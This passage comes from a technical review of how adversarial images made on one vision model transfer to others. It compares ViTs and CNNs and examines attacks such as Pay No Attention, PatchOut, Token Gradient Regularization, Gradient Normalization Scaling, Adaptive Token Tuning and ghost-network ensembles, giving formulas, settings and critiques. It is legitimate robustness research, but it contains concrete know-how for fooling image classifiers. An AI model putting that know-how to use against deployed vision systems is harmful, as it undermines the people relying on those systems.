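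Adversarial images made on ViT-B/16 using PGD with a budget of 16 fooled DeiT-B 29.5% of the time, Swin-B 14.0%, and ResNet-50 10.2%. As expected, Swin-B fell between DeiT-B, a plain transformer, and ResNet-50, a CNN. But the images fooled VGG16, an older CNN, 17.0% of the time, more often than they fooled Swin-B.

The order also depends on the attack. With a momentum attack, adversarial images made on the ViT fooled ResNet-50 21.6% of the time and Swin 18.7%. With an attack that randomly resizes and pads the image at each step, they fooled Swin 53.4% of the time and ResNet-50 36.7%. They fooled DeiT-B far more often than either under all three attacks, so the result for DeiT seems solid. These tests don't settle whether Swin is closer to a ViT or to a ResNet.

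Yu and colleagues found that attacks transferred less well as models grew larger, and that patch size had more effect than model size, especially between transformers. Among CNNs, adversarial images made on ResNet-50 fooled DenseNet-121 49.0% of the time but Inception v3 only 12.2%. Yu and colleagues note that ResNet and DenseNet both have connections that skip layers, and suspect that Inception's unusual way of splitting up its convolutions protects it.

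Curl, Ampomah and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, report much higher transfer rates on four sets of medical images, including skin lesions and chest X-rays. Averaged over seven attacks and five budgets, attacks between different transformers succeeded 91.1% to 93.4% of the time, while attacks between different CNNs succeeded 72.0% to 82.4% of the time. They conclude that transformers have more similar vulnerabilities than CNNs. Their three transformers were ViT-B/16, DeiT and Swin, so the result appears to contradict the weak transfer from ViT to Swin on ImageNet.

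These figures may not apply to ImageNet, because Curl and colleagues used models with ImageNet weights and did not fine-tune them on the medical images. Their success rate would also include images that a model misclassified before the attack. A classifier guessing at random among the nine tissue types in one dataset would be wrong 89% of the time without any attack.

The effect of the budget also suggests that the perturbations did not cause most of the errors. Average success between transformers stayed within 91.4% to 92.8% as the budget rose from 2 to 32, but a sixteenfold increase should have caused many more errors if the perturbations were the main cause. The study also tested transfer only within each family, so it provides no evidence about attacks between transformers and convolutional networks.

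### Why the two directions differ

Attacks made on ViTs often fool CNNs more than attacks made on CNNs fool ViTs. In the ImageNet matrix above, adversarial images made on ViT-B/16 fooled ResNet-50 44.0% of the time, compared with 23.8% in the other direction. Yu and colleagues found rates of 10.2% and 2.3% for the same pair with PGD alone.

Similarity between architectures can't explain this difference, because the similarity between a ViT and a ResNet is the same whichever model the attack starts from. Something else must differ between the two directions, such as how easy each model is to fool or how general its adversarial images are.

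The results of Yu and colleagues suggest that transfer depends a good deal on the target. Images made on ViT-B/16 fooled DenseNet-121 only 11.4% of the time, compared with 49.0% for those made on ResNet-50, so the ViT was the worse surrogate for attacking this CNN. The ViT was a harder target for the ResNet's images than the ResNet was for the ViT's. Not all transformers are good surrogates. PGD images made on Swin-B fooled an average of 2.7 of the 18 models, counting Swin-B itself, while those made on ViT-B/16 fooled 5.1 and those made on ResNet-50 fooled 4.2.

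Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and Déforges (2021), in *Reveal of Vision Transformers Robustness against Adversarial Attacks*, found the same asymmetry with two attacks that query the surrogate without using its gradient, so the cause can't lie only in how gradients pass through attention or convolution. Their plain ViTs had extra pre-training that their CNNs lacked, which might have made the ViTs harder to fool, but the asymmetry also held for transformers with added local processing, which they trained from scratch on the same ImageNet data as the CNNs.

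Aldahdooh and colleagues suggest that these perturbations mainly disturb local features, to which ViTs are less sensitive. The evidence on frequency is mixed. Caro and colleagues found the highest-frequency perturbations in CNNs, which would fit this explanation. But in the example images from Aldahdooh and colleagues' own study, perturbations made on a ResNet are concentrated at low frequencies, while those made on ViTs are spread across the whole spectrum.

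Attacks don't always transfer better from ViTs to CNNs than from CNNs to ViTs, either. On CIFAR-100, Mahmood and colleagues found the reverse with ResNets. Adversarial images made on ViT-B/16 fooled a 56-layer ResNet 9.0% of the time, while images made on the ResNet fooled the ViT 22.2% of the time.

### Which design choices matter

With enough models, researchers can study which parts of an architecture are associated with high transfer. In *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability*, Hwang, Han and colleagues (2022) compared 69 ImageNet classifiers with accuracies between 79% and 83%. They excluded models that had used extra training data, distillation or unusual input sizes. These criteria remove some of the differences that complicate smaller transfer matrices.

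For each pair of models $A$ and $B$, they ran PGD with a budget of 8 on pictures that both classified correctly. Let $r_{A\to B}$ be the share of images made on $A$ that fool $B$. Apart from a small minimum value that keeps the logarithm defined, their similarity score is

$$\mathrm{SAT}(A,B) = \log\!\left(100 \cdot \frac{r_{A\to B} + r_{B\to A}}{2}\right)$$

If 20% of $A$'s adversarial images fool $B$ and 10% of $B$'s fool $A$, the average is 15% and the score is the natural logarithm of 15, about 2.7. If every image fools the other model, the score is 4.6. Averaging the two directions makes the score symmetric, as a measure of similarity should be, but hides any difference between them.

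Hwang and colleagues then described each model by 13 components and fitted a regression that predicted the score from the components on which two models differed. They measured each component's importance by shuffling its values and checking how much the predictions changed. The basic type of architecture, such as CNN or transformer, mattered most. The design of the input layer mattered about as much as the choice of normalisation, the activation function or the presence of attention. Convolutions that process each channel separately to reduce computation made little difference.

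When they grouped the models by score, several groups crossed the usual family lines:

- ConvNeXt-T, a CNN, was in the same group as Swin-T. Most models in this group cut the picture into 4 × 4 patches at the input.
- ResMLP-S24 and gMLP-S, which are neither CNNs nor standard transformers, joined ViT-S and DeiT. This group typically uses 16 × 16 patches and keeps the same number of tokens throughout.
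- PiT and Visformer were together in a group of transformers that mostly reduce the picture's resolution early on.
- A ViT with 32 × 32 patches was in a mixed group made up largely of CNNs, away from the ViT with 16 × 16 patches.

These groups suggest that how a model first divides the image affects which attacks it shares with other models, sometimes more than whether it uses attention. This fits the effect of patch size that Yu and colleagues found. The link is still only a correlation, because designers tend to adopt components together. A model with 16 × 16 patches usually also has a particular normalisation and activation function, and the regression can't fully separate their effects.

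A similarity score based on transfer can show which models share adversarial images, but using it to argue that similar models share more of them would be circular. Klause and Bunzel (2025), in *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*, used a separate measure, centered kernel alignment, which is high when pairs of images with similar internal vectors in one network also have similar vectors in the other. For some types of attack, a model trained on these scores predicted transfer success with over 90% accuracy. But the results varied considerably between subsets of the data, and Klause and Bunzel call for more research before generalising from them. The study tested only CNNs, and all the similarity scores fell between 0.32 and 0.57, so it doesn't show whether the relationship holds between CNNs and transformers.

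### How different the two families are

Wei, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Vision Transformers*, instead take transfer between the families to suggest that the implicit biases of transformers and CNNs are "not as different as one might suspect". Their attack ignores the gradients that pass through the attention weights and perturbs random subsets of patches. Using four transformers as surrogates, it succeeded on average 58.7% of the time against eight transformers and 42.6% against four CNNs without defences.

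A separate test with ViT-B/16 as the surrogate compares this attack with plain I-FGSM. I-FGSM fooled other transformers 27.0% of the time and CNNs 10.6% of the time, while the new attack fooled them 59.2% and 36.2% of the time. The success rate on CNNs rose from about two fifths of the rate on transformers to about three fifths, but the gap between the two rates widened from 16 to 23 percentage points.

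The large improvement against CNNs partly supports Wei and colleagues. The CNNs were already vulnerable to perturbations made on a ViT, but I-FGSM had missed many of these perturbations. A low success rate in a transfer matrix therefore shows that a particular attack failed to find a common weakness, and a better attack may still find one. But the conclusion about implicit biases goes further than the evidence. Two of the four surrogates, PiT and Visformer, borrow from CNN design, and the transformers and CNNs may share weaknesses because they learned from the same ImageNet photographs.

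This problem affects all the matrices because they compare finished models, which differ in training data, augmentation and training recipe as well as in architecture. Hwang and colleagues measured how much differences other than architecture can matter by comparing models with the same architecture. Changing only the random starting weights left the score at about 4.2, or a success rate of roughly 68%. Changing the training regime, including augmentation and the type of supervision, lowered it to 3.27 for ResNet-50 and 3.44 for ViT-S, or roughly 26% and 31%. The average across the 69 different architectures was 2.73, or roughly 15%.

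Architecture thus appears to matter more than training, but even this comparison doesn't fully separate the two, because the 69 models differ somewhat in how they were trained. To isolate the effect of architecture, researchers would need to train ViTs and CNNs on the same data with the same recipe, match their accuracy and input size, and measure transfer in both directions.

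## Attacks that weaken surrogate-specific gradients inside a transformer

The attack by Wei and colleagues transfers better than I-FGSM partly because it deletes some of the ViT's gradient, and several later attacks share this design. These attacks leave the surrogate's forward pass, from pixels to class scores, unchanged. In the backward pass, from the loss to the pixels, the attacker weakens or deletes the parts of the gradient that they believe are surrogate-specific. The result is no longer the true gradient of the surrogate's loss, so it should be less effective for fooling the surrogate but, if the attacker has chosen well, more effective for fooling other models.

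The Skip Gradient Method, which dates from 2020, did this first for CNNs. A block with a residual connection computes $z + f(z)$, so by the chain rule the gradient picks up a factor of $1 + f'(z)$ on its way back through the block. The 1 comes from the residual connection and $f'(z)$ from the module beside it, such as a group of convolutions. The method replaces the factor with

$$1 + \gamma f'(z), \qquad 0 < \gamma \le 1$$

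so that less of the gradient comes through the module. Multiplying the entire gradient by $\gamma$ would have no effect, because the attack keeps only the signs. Weakening the module can change signs because the residual connection still carries its share at full strength.

Wang, Mo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Adversarial Transferability of Generalized "Skip Connections"*, extended the method to ViTs, where attention and the MLP each have a residual connection. The same $\gamma$ applies to both modules, so the part of the gradient that passes through both is multiplied by $\gamma^2$. In a small experiment on CNNs, they computed attacks on a ResNet-18 and tested them on VGG19. Deleting the module gradients in the last two blocks raised the success rate from 52.5% to 62.1%. They point out that deleting them in every block would lower the success rate, because the remaining gradient would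 contain very little information about the picture.

### Pay No Attention and PatchOut

Pay No Attention (PNA), from Wei and colleagues, leaves the MLPs alone and deletes only the gradient that passes through the attention weights. The output of an attention head, $AV$, depends on the tokens through both the attention weights $A$ and the values $V$. By the product rule, a small change to the tokens changes the output by

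$$d(AV) = A\,(dV) + (dA)\,V$$

The term $A\,(dV)$ is the effect of changing the values while the weights stay fixed, and $(dA)\,V$ is the effect of changing the weights. PNA sets $dA = 0$ in the backward pass, which treats the attention weights as constants. Wei and colleagues assume that attention has "highly model-specific properties" and that an attack exploiting them will not transfer.

A small example shows how much this can matter. Suppose an image has two single-number tokens, 1 and 2, and the query, key and value weights are all 1. The second token's query is 2, so its scores are 2 × 1 = 2 for the first token and 2 × 2 = 4 for itself. The softmax converts them into weights of 0.119 and 0.881, so its output is 0.119 × 1 + 0.881 × 2 = 1.881.

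When the first token rises slightly, the value path raises the output at a rate of 0.119, the first token's weight. Through the attention path, the first token's score rises at a rate of 2, so its weight rises at a rate of 2 × 0.119 × 0.881 = 0.210 and the second token's weight falls at the same rate. This moves the average from 2 towards 1, changing the output at a rate of −0.210. The full gradient is therefore 0.119 − 0.210 = −0.091, while the PNA gradient is +0.119.

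If a larger output raises the loss, an ordinary sign-based attack lowers the first token and PNA raises it. PNA's direction is wrong on this surrogate, because raising the token from 1 to 1.1 reduces the output from 1.881 to 1.872. Raising the token would be correct on a model that always combines the two tokens with weights of 0.119 and 0.881, but lowering it would be correct on another transformer whose attention responds like the surrogate's. PNA should therefore help when the attention of other models responds differently from the surrogate's, but whether it does has to be tested.

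Wei and colleagues divided the 12 attention layers of ViT-Base into three groups of four and tried all eight combinations of keeping and deleting each group's attention gradients. The success rate against unseen models fell as they kept more gradients, from 42.5% with all of them deleted to 29.9% with all of them kept (27.0% in the paper's later ablation).

PatchOut, published with PNA, acts on the picture instead of the network's internal gradients. At each step, it applies the perturbation to a random subset of the patches and computes the gradient from this partly perturbed picture. Of the seven subset sizes that Wei and colleagues tried, 130 of the 196 patches worked best. Their full attack also rewards larger perturbations. With a mask $M$ that is one inside the chosen patches and zero elsewhere, it maximises

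$$J(x + M \odot \delta,\, y) + \lambda \lVert \delta \rVert_2$$

where $\delta$ is the perturbation, $\lVert \delta \rVert_2$ its overall size and $\lambda = 0.1$. The perturbation budget still applies.

The table gives success rates in per cent for attacks generated on ViT-Base. The last column covers CNNs trained on adversarial images to resist such attacks.

| Parts of the attack in use | Other transformers | Ordinary CNNs | Adversarially trained CNNs |
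|---|---|---|---|
| None (I-FGSM) | 27.0 | 10.6 | 5.5 |
| PatchOut | 34.9 | 12.6 | 7.1 |
| Size term | 37.8 | 16.6 | 10.0 |
| PNA | 42.5 | 18.8 | 11.0 |
| PatchOut and size term | 48.8 | 24.6 | 14.7 |
| PNA and size term | 49.7 | 22.4 | 13.5 |
| All three | 59.2 | 36.2 | 23.9 |

PNA produces the largest gain of any single part, but the size term, which only enlarges the perturbation and does not involve attention, produces nearly as much. PNA could also enlarge the perturbation by deleting gradients, if the remaining gradient changes sign less often from step to step, but Wei and colleagues did not measure this. Size is unlikely to fully explain PNA's gain, because adding PNA to an attack that already had PatchOut and the size term still improved success by more than 10 points against both transformers and ordinary CNNs.

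Wei and colleagues also suggest that PNA helps by weakening interactions between patches, since earlier research found that perturbations transfer better when their parts interact less. Their comparison gives this explanation little support. An attack designed to reduce such interactions directly had an average success rate of 27.1% across four surrogates and eight target transformers, compared with 26.2% for I-FGSM. However, that attack was designed for CNNs, so it may not suit transformers.

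### Token Gradient Regularization

PNA deletes all gradients that pass through the attention weights, including useful ones, and keeps the rest, including gradients in the MLPs that may be just as specific to the surrogate. In *Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Vision Transformers with Token Gradient Regularization*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2023) instead choose which gradients to delete by their size. They argue that when gradients inside the network vary widely from token to token, the attack concentrates on features that matter only to the surrogate. They attribute the variance to a few tokens with extreme gradients, which they call "model-specific and unstable". They support this by citing earlier research on the variance of pixel gradients, but do not test it on other models.

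Token Gradient Regularization (TGR) edits the gradient in three places in every layer: the attention map (the matrix $A$ for each head), the queries, keys and values, and the MLP. It treats each channel separately, where a channel is one position in the tokens' vectors or, for the attention map, one head. If $g_i$ is the gradient for token $i$ in one channel, the edited gradient is

$$\tilde g_i = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if token } i \text{ is extreme} \\ s\, g_i & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

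The extreme tokens are the $k$ with the highest gradients and the $k$ with the lowest. Zhang and colleagues use $k = 1$. The factor $s$ is 0.25 for the attention map and the MLP and 0.75 for the queries, keys and values. Each entry in the attention map concerns a pair of tokens, so the method deletes the whole row and column of each extreme entry in the map.

For example, if four tokens have gradients of 8, 1, 2 and −6 in one MLP channel, the edited gradients are 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0. Here "lowest" is interpreted as most negative, even though the paper ranks tokens by "gradient magnitude", because deleting the gradient closest to zero would change almost nothing.

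TGR thus deletes outliers and, like the Skip Gradient Method, weakens the modules in general. Zhang and colleagues applied it to one component at a time, with ViT-Base as the surrogate. The next table compares their success rates with PNA's from the same tests. All the attacks use momentum.

| Edit to the gradient | Eight transformers, including the surrogate | Ordinary CNNs | Adversarially trained CNNs |
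|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.2 | 29.0 | 19.5 |
| TGR, MLP only | 57.3 | 30.0 | 19.9 |
| TGR, queries, keys and values only | 64.1 | 33.7 | 23.1 |
| TGR, attention map only | 67.4 | 38.1 | 25.4 |
| TGR, all three | 73.6 | 42.7 | 29.3 |
| PNA | 67.4 | 38.8 | 26.3 |

The transformer averages in the table include the surrogate, which these attacks fool nearly every time. On the seven unseen transformers alone, full TGR raised the success rate from 49.9% to 69.8%, a larger gain than in the table's averages.

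When TGR edits only the attention map, it does no better than PNA. TGR deletes only the extreme attention gradients and scales the rest to a quarter of their size, while PNA deletes them all. If the extreme gradients were harmful and the rest were useful, TGR should have done better. Its advantage over PNA comes from also editing the other two components, so the wider edit may matter more than the choice of extreme tokens.

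When Zhang and colleagues varied $k$, success rose from $k = 0$ to $k = 1$ and fell after $k = 3$. They attribute the fall to distortion of the original gradient. If they kept the factor $s$ in place at $k = 0$, the rise shows that deleting tokens helps beyond the general weakening of the gradient. It doesn't show that the deleted tokens have to be extreme, which would require a comparison with deleting the same number of tokens at random. Random deletion might plausibly work too, since PatchOut improved transfer by choosing patches at random.

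Zhang and colleagues also measured the gradient variance that they blame for poor transfer. Averaged over the layers of ViT-Base, it was 38.7 for the momentum attack and 4.4 for TGR. But TGR lowers the variance by construction, since multiplying a set of gradients by 0.25 divides their variance by 16 whether or not they are specific to the surrogate.

The benefit extends beyond transformers. When Zhang and colleagues applied TGR to the feature maps of a ResNet, which has no attention, the attack's success rate against Inception v3 rose from 59.1% to 75.5%. But weakening modules indiscriminately can reduce transfer. With Visformer as the surrogate, the Skip Gradient Method lowered the average success rate against the seven unseen transformers from 42.5% to 37.3%, while PNA and TGR raised it.

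### Gradient Normalization Scaling

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Vision Transformers through Gradient Normalization Scaling*, agree with Zhang and colleagues that some gradients cause overfitting but disagree about which ones. They argue that large gradients give an attack most of its power, so deleting them weakens it considerably. They attribute most of the overfitting to "mild gradients", which contribute little to the attack and can therefore be removed without weakening it much.

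Gradient Normalization Scaling (GNS) works on whole channels of the gradient in the attention module. For each channel $l$, it computes $\mu_l$, the average absolute size of the gradients in that channel. It then computes the mean $\mu$ and the standard deviation $\sigma$ of these averages across all channels. A channel counts as mild if

$$\mu_l < \mu + u\sigma$$

where $u$ is normally 1. The method leaves the other channels unchanged and rescales the gradients $g_l$ in the mild ones:

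$$g_l \leftarrow g_l \cdot \tanh\left(\left|\frac{g_l - \mu}{\sigma}\right|\right)$$

Since tanh is 0 at 0, 0.76 at 1 and 0.96 at 2, a gradient equal to $\mu$ becomes zero and one that is two standard deviations away keeps 96% of its magnitude.

This formula fits the premise only loosely. With $u = 1$, "mild" covers every channel except the unusually strong ones, and the formula weakens gradients near the average the most, rather than the smallest ones. If $\mu = 2$ and $\sigma = 1$, a gradient of 2 becomes zero while a gradient of 0.1 keeps 96% of its strength. A gradient of −2 is also almost unchanged, because the formula as printed compares a signed gradient with an average of absolute sizes.

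Zhu and colleagues' intuitive explanation also has a gap. They suggest that small gradients lead to small updates, which make the attack too sensitive to fine detail. But their attack, like the others here, uses only the sign of the pixel gradient, so every pixel moves by the same amount at each step. Weak gradients could still harm the attack, because the sign step moves a pixel with a tiny, unreliable gradient as far as one with a large gradient.

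In Zhu and colleagues' main test, on ViT-Base, removing mild gradients gave higher success rates than removing extreme ones at every value of $u$ from −1 to 1. The mild group goes from containing few channels to containing most of them across that range, so the result doesn't simply depend on how much the attacker removes. This is reasonable evidence that the strong channels are worth keeping. The choice mattered less on CaiT, a deeper transformer, where all success rates were between about 75.5% and 77.3%.

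This does not directly contradict TGR, because TGR removes the most extreme token gradients within a channel, while GNS compares whole channels. A strong channel may be useful overall and still contain a token whose gradient hurts transfer.

By the paper's figures, attacks that use ViT-Base as the surrogate succeed against 14 unseen models at an average rate of 38.1% with no edit, 60.0% with TGR and 59.8% with GNS alone. The two edits rest on opposite premises but transfer about equally well on this surrogate, so it is hard to conclude that either one found the surrogate-specific gradient. The full published attack does better than TGR because it adds High-Frequency Adaptation, which varies the image's frequencies at each step.

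The threshold also has little influence. When Zhu and colleagues varied $u$ from −1 to 1 in the full attack, the success rate against each unseen model varied by at most 3 percentage points. At $u = -1$, GNS edits only channels more than one standard deviation weaker than average, and the printed formula would leave most of their gradients at over three quarters of their original strength. Yet the success rate against Inception v3 was 65.5%, compared with 55.2% for High-Frequency Adaptation alone. Such a small edit seems unlikely to produce that gain, and Zhu and colleagues do not explain it.

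### Adaptive Token Tuning

Ming, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attack on Vision Transformer with Adaptive Token Tuning*, also object to how TGR deletes extreme gradients, but they keep its focus on them. The largest gradient may belong to a feature that matters for classification, so they weaken it instead. They also adjust each layer in relation to its neighbour, whereas TGR treats every layer independently. Their method, Adaptive Token Tuning (ATT), multiplies the largest token gradient in each channel by

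$$\gamma + \lambda\left(1 - \sqrt{\frac{\Phi_l}{\Phi_{l+1}}}\right)$$

where $\Phi_l$ is the variance of the token gradients in layer $l$ and $\Phi_{l+1}$ is the variance in the next deeper layer, which the backward pass has already crossed. In the attention map, the factor applies to the whole row and column of the largest entry.

Ming and colleagues set $\gamma = 0.5$ and $\lambda = 0.01$. If the two layers have equal variance, the factor is 0.5. If layer $l$ has four times the variance of the next, the factor is 0.5 + 0.01 × (1 − 2) = 0.49. Unless the variances differ enormously, the method roughly halves the largest gradient. Even so, adapting the factor raised average success by 0.6 to 3.8 points compared with keeping it fixed, depending on the surrogate and the type of target.

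With ViT-Base as the surrogate, the version with the fixed factor succeeded on 72.5% of images against unseen transformers and 46.2% against ordinary CNNs, compared with 69.8% and 42.7% for TGR. Weakening extreme gradients can improve transfer a good deal, but deleting them seems to lose something that works on other models. This bears on TGR's premise, because deleting these gradients should have been at least as effective if they reflected only the surrogate's peculiarities. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because TGR also weakens the gradients that are not extreme.

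ATT's second component reuses the idea behind PNA. It sets the gradient through the attention map to zero in layers beyond a chosen depth and weakens it in earlier ones. Ming and colleagues adopt the idea from earlier research that attention is generic in shallow layers and model-specific in deep ones. *TESSER* (2025) repeats this premise, citing earlier studies, and also cuts off attention gradients beyond a fixed layer.

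The ablation gives the idea only weak support. As Ming and colleagues increased the number of truncated layers in ViT-Base from none to all 12, average attack success stayed between about 59.8% and 60.7%. Success varied by less than 2 points on each of the four surrogates, and attacks from Visformer worked best with no truncation. Since ATT already weakens attention gradients in other ways, truncation may have had little left to remove. But if deep attention were a major source of surrogate-specific gradient, changing the number of truncated layers should have had a larger effect.

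The third component of ATT replaces PatchOut's random selection of patches. ATT estimates each patch's importance from the surrogate's features and gradients, then discards unimportant patches more often than important ones. It also discards more patches in later steps. With ViT-Base as the surrogate, these changes raised success from 77.1% to 80.3% against transformers and from 51.7% to 54.1% against ordinary CNNs, compared with ATT using random selection. The gain is some evidence against the idea that attacks fail because they concentrate on regions that matter mainly to the surrogate, since ATT favours the regions that matter most to the surrogate. The evidence is not decisive, because the schedule for discarding patches changed along with the selection.

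A fuller ablation in the paper does not establish which parts of ATT are responsible for its results. It has two tables that switch components on and off, the first for the edits to the attention map, the queries, keys and values, and the MLP, and the second for adaptive weakening and two kinds of truncation. Both tables contain the same 24 success rates for ViT-Base, so at least one of them is almost certainly mislabelled. The second table also gives 70.4% against transformers for adaptive weakening alone, while a separate experiment gives 73.5%.

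Ming and colleagues prove that shrinking the largest gradient reduces the variance, assuming that gradient is far above the average. They do not prove that lower variance improves transfer, and they acknowledge that this link "still lacked theoretical support". Their experiments also raise doubts about the link, because larger values of $\lambda$ made the variance smoother across layers but did not always increase success against other models.

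### Whether the weakened gradients are specific to the surrogate

All four methods choose which gradients to weaken using only the surrogate. PNA uses the gradient's path, TGR its rank among tokens, GNS the strength of its channel, and ATT its rank and depth. None of these properties shows that a gradient is specific to the surrogate. A dog's face, for instance, might produce extreme gradients in every model that recognises dogs, and a weak gradient might reflect a texture that only the surrogate responds to.

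An attack's high success rate on the surrogate doesn't show what kind of gradients its edits remove. With ViT-Base as the surrogate, PNA and TGR fooled it on every image in the TGR paper's tests, and GNS and ATT fooled it on 99.9% of images in their own papers' tests, even though all four attacks use a distorted gradient. The discarded gradients were therefore unnecessary for fooling the surrogate. They might have been specific to it, redundant, or so noisy that they kept pushing pixels back and forth.

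A direct test would check whether the edit brings the surrogate's pixel gradient closer to those of several other models on the same image. It would compare gradients at the pixels because a ViT's tokens have no exact counterpart in a CNN. It would also need a control that weakens an equal amount of gradient, chosen at random. The four methods' ablations instead measure final success rates, and sometimes the variance inside the surrogate, so they show that an edit works but not what it removed.

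Other evidence suggests that deep attention gradients can be useful. *Improving the Adversarial Transferability of Vision Transformers with Virtual Dense Connection* (2024), which shares several authors with TGR, does nearly the opposite of truncation. Its attack leaves the forward pass unchanged but adds connections to the backward pass that carry gradients from deeper attention maps and MLPs back towards the image. It improved transfer between ViTs by 8.2% and from ViTs to CNNs by 7.2% over the best earlier methods. If deep attention gradients were mostly specific to the surrogate, giving them more routes to the pixels should have made transfer worse.

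Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Commonality-Oriented Gradient Optimization*, argue that earlier attacks regularise gradients uniformly within a surrogate and make too little use of what models trained on the same task share and what is unique to each. Their attack strengthens perturbations of the shared information and suppresses perturbations specific to individual models.

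## Attacks that vary the surrogate instead of identifying its peculiarities

Some attacks make many altered versions of the surrogate and search for one perturbation that works on all of them, so that the peculiarities of any single version average out. Unlike PNA, TGR, GNS and ATT, these attacks don't have to guess which gradients are specific to the surrogate. PatchOut similarly varies the image by perturbing a new set of patches at each step, but these attacks alter the network itself, usually in the forward pass.

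### The averaging argument

Suppose an attacker has $n$ altered versions of a surrogate, and version $i$ gives the pixel gradient

$$g_i = c + s_i, \qquad \mathbb{E}[s_i] = 0$$

where $c$ is common to all the versions and $s_i$ is specific to one. The average over the versions is

$$\bar g = c + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i$$

If the specific parts are independent and each has variance $\sigma^2$ at a given pixel, their average over $n$ versions has variance $\sigma^2/n$, so averaging ten versions shrinks the typical error by a factor of about three. Suppose the shared part $c$ is +1 for one pixel value, and the specific parts in four versions are −3, +2, +2 and −1. An attack on the first version alone would lower the value because that version's gradient is −2, but an attack on all four would raise it because their average gradient is +1.

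However, the part of the gradient common to all the versions, $c$, may not be common to all models, because every version inherits the surrogate's trained weights. If $u$ is the part that works on other models and $b$ is a peculiarity that every version inherits, then $c = u + b$, and averaging doesn't remove $b$. Averaging helps only if the alterations make the peculiarity differ from version to version, so that it becomes part of the version-specific term $s_i$. The attacker doesn't have to know what the peculiarity is, but does have to choose alterations that make it vary.

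In *Learning Transferable Adversarial Examples via Ghost Networks*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2018) tested the idea on CNNs. They made altered versions, or ghosts, of a trained network by randomly switching off features in every layer. In networks with residual connections, they instead multiplied each one by a random number close to one. Using a new ghost at every step takes no more computation than a plain attack, and a momentum attack adds up the gradients from all the ghosts so far. The table gives average success rates (%) against unseen networks, with a ResNet-50 surrogate and a budget of 8.

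| Networks attacked | Relative cost | I-FGSM | MI-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| The unaltered network | 1 | 16.3 | 29.4 |
| One ghost, the same at every step | 1 | 8.4 | 17.4 |
| Ten ghosts, one per step | 1 | 23.4 | 39.4 |
| Ten ghosts, all of them at every step | 10 | 28.8 | 44.5 |
| 100 ghosts, ten new ones per step | 10 | 35.9 | 50.6 |

A single ghost network is a worse surrogate than the unaltered network, so the gain comes from combining ghosts, as the averaging argument predicts. However, *Proving Common Mechanisms Shared by Twelve Methods of Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (2022) argues that switching off features helps by weakening interactions between parts of the perturbation.

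Theory suggests that versions of one network are a poor substitute for separately trained networks. *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack* proves an upper limit on transferability error that falls as the attacker adds surrogates and rises as their weights become more dependent on each other. Ghost networks, which share nearly all their weights, did worse than ensembles of several models in a benchmark by Wang and colleagues, who attribute the result to the gh
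ost networks' limited diversity. The comparison may be unfair, because the ghost attack fooled Inception v3, supposedly one of its four surrogates, on only 51.6% of images. It may have used only the ResNet-50.

### A prediction from every layer

A ViT offers a ready-made set of versions, because its class token exists after every layer. Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2021), in *On Improving Adversarial Transferability of Vision Transformers*, passed the class token from each layer through the model's final normalisation and classifier. For layers $f_1, \dots, f_n$ and classifier $h$, this gives $n$ classifiers of increasing depth:

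$$F_k(x) = h(f_k(\cdots f_1(x))), \qquad k = 1, \dots, n$$

The self-ensemble attack raises the losses of a set of classifiers together. These classifiers are shortened copies of the surrogate rather than random variants, and many of them perform badly. In the DeiT models, predictions from the first six layers were almost never correct, because the classifier had been trained only on the last layer's class token.

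Token refinement corrects this with a small module after each layer. The module arranges the 196 patch tokens back into a 14 × 14 grid, applies a convolutional block and averages the result into one vector. It then adds this vector to a linearly transformed class token and passes the sum to the classifier. Naseer and colleagues trained only these modules, for one pass through ImageNet.

With DeiT-B as the surrogate for a momentum attack, self-ensemble raised the success rate against ResNet-152 from 44.7% to 54.3%, and adding refinement raised it to 70.2%. Against the transformer ViT-L, the three rates were 57.5%, 70.4% and 81.3%. With the much smaller DeiT-T as the surrogate, the success rate against ResNet-152 was 45.6% with or without self-ensemble, and adding refinement raised it to 54.0%.

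Refinement adds new trained weights, some of them in a convolution, so it may help by making the surrogate more like a CNN. One set of results fits this explanation. When the attack on DeiT-B also resized the image at random, refinement added 5 to 7 points to self-ensemble's results against each of four CNNs but changed its results against four of five transformers by about a point or less. Self-ensemble also changes how much each layer contributes. Gradients from all the classifiers pass through the first layer, but only those from the deepest classifier pass through the last. The attack therefore gives less weight to deep layers, much as ATT is designed to do, so averaging may not explain all of the improvement.

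### Shuffled patches

Zhou, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Restructure Embedded Patches*, shuffled the tokens entering the attention layers. At every step, they chose at random, separately for each layer, whether to shuffle its tokens.

Since self-attention is permutation equivariant, shuffling its input in a plain ViT only reorders its output. The shuffle matters because the residual connection then adds the original tokens in their original order. With $\Pi$ as the matrix that reorders the tokens, the first half of the layer becomes

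$$z' = \Pi\,\mathrm{MSA}(\mathrm{LN}(z)) + z$$

so each patch receives an update that attention computed for a different patch. Zhou and colleagues say that shuffling gives attention more diverse connections between patches. In a plain ViT, that can be true only in later layers, which work on the mismatched tokens. In the shuffled layer itself, every pair of patches has the same attention weight as before.

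Adding the shuffle to a momentum attack on ViT-B/16 raised average success against nine models from 20.0% to 35.5%. With DeiT-small as the surrogate, average success rose from 27.3% to 53.1%. Across eleven surrogates, success rose and then fell as shuffling became more frequent, and the best threshold for the random draw was usually between 0.15 and 0.45. Zhou and colleagues chose a separate threshold for each surrogate after testing on 60 target models. An attacker without access to the targets could not tune the threshold directly and might get smaller gains.

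They also suggest that shuffling keeps the surrogate's attention on the object. In their example heat maps, the surrogate's region of interest gradually moves off the object under the plain attack but stays on it under the shuffled attack, close to the region a ResNet-50 uses. This would support the idea that attacks fail to transfer because they fit model-specific regions, but a few heat maps can't show how often this happens or whether it causes the better transfer.

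### Forward Propagation Refinement

Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision Transformers via Forward Propagation Refinement*, changed both the attention maps and the token embeddings. Attention map diversification multiplies each attention weight by a random factor and then applies the softmax again:

$$A' = \mathrm{softmax}(A \odot M), \qquad M_{ij} \sim U(1-d,\; 1+d)$$

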